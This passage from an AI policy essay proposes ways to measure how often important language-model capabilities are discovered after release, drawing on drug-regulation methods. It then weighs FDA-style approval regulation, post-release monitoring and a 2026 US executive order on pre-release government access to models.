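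The researchers would then need to decide which discoveries count as important before looking at any cases. For instance, a discovery might count if it raised a model's success on a useful or dangerous task from below 10% to above 50%, or if it led the developer to change its safeguards. Someone would also have to reproduce it on the original version of the model, with no further training and at a cost that ordinary users could afford. Without such conditions, the count would include new systems and lucky answers along with latent capabilities. The researchers should also record abilities that turned out to be weaker than advertised, so that the study could show whether abilities were more often missed or overstated.

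Two people with no ties to the developers could classify each case independently, with a third settling disagreements. They should publish how often they disagreed, since applying the definition of an important ability takes a lot of judgement. They would also have to ask developers, confidentially if necessary, what the companies knew at release, since a discovery that surprises the public, like the one about chess, may not surprise the company.

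Two years of follow-up might be enough for a first result, though the year-and-a-half delay with step-by-step prompting suggests that longer would be better. Developers would retire some models before the two years were up. The Kaplan-Meier method, which Lasser and colleagues used for recently approved drugs, can allow for different lengths of follow-up, but it can't correct for people largely losing interest in a model once a better one appears. When they stop exploring the old model, its latent capabilities will go unreported, just as the side effects of rarely used drugs do.

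One remedy would be to search deliberately for undiscovered abilities. Each year, a team could try the best new prompts and scaffolds on every model on the list, with the same budget for each. Developers would have to keep old versions available to researchers, but this costs much less than a large drug trial.

An estimate of how often important abilities are discovered late would be rough, but still more useful than another list of surprising anecdotes. If researchers made an important late discovery in 6 of 40 models, the estimated rate would be 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 30%. Models from the same developer also tend to share abilities, so 40 models would provide less information than 40 unrelated drugs.

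### Proposals modelled on drug regulation

The Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths led Congress to require in 1938 that companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Several authors have proposed something similar for AI. Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop looked for lessons in the FDA's methods in *Safe before sale* (2023), a discussion paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. *Certified Safe* gives a detailed plan for approval regulation, under which a company could not legally release a model until a regulator had approved it on the basis of experiments. It cites the FDA as a precedent but takes most of its procedure from aircraft certification.

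Under that plan, a developer would need permission before training any model that required more than a set amount of computation. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would propose an experiment to check each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would verify the results. Approval would come with conditions on how the developer could release the model and what the developer had to do afterwards. Oversight would start earlier than it does for drugs in human trials, partly because thieves could steal a model, or the developer could use it internally, before its release.

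*Certified Safe* itself identifies five difficulties. Developers might use unapproved models in secret. The regulator might be unable to write a complete list of requirements, or to find reliable experiments to test them. The amount of computation might be a poor guide to which models are dangerous. The paperwork might slow down innovation.

The problems with requirements and experiments are most serious for latent capabilities. A regulator can demand a test only for an ability that somebody has thought of, and a company can run only tests that people know how to design. Aircraft have a much narrower purpose than general-purpose models, so their possible failures are easier to list. Drug approval hasn't prevented late discoveries. Requiring approval for AI models could still be worthwhile if it stopped the most obviously dangerous releases, but it would not make surprises rare.

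Stein and Dunlop later proposed with Jamie Bernardi that governments monitor models after release, as the FDA does with drugs. Governments would combine reports of harm with data on who uses AI and for what, such as the number of requests from each industry or how often applications let a model use tools. They might start cheaply by cataloguing public reports, then create an ombudsman for citizens' complaints, and eventually require companies to report major incidents.

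Monitoring models after release seems better suited to finding latent capabilities than approval alone, because nobody has to predict them first. But Stein and colleagues acknowledge that industry-funded monitoring can be poor. Such monitoring would also focus mainly on harm, as existing incident databases do.

By late 2026 the United States had moved some way towards an approval system for AI models without formally adopting one. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But Lawfare's analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice, given that Anthropic was forced to withdraw its models that month and OpenAI agreed, at the government's request, to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. Thirty days is long enough to run many tests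 in parallel, but it probably would not have been long enough to discover step-by-step prompting.
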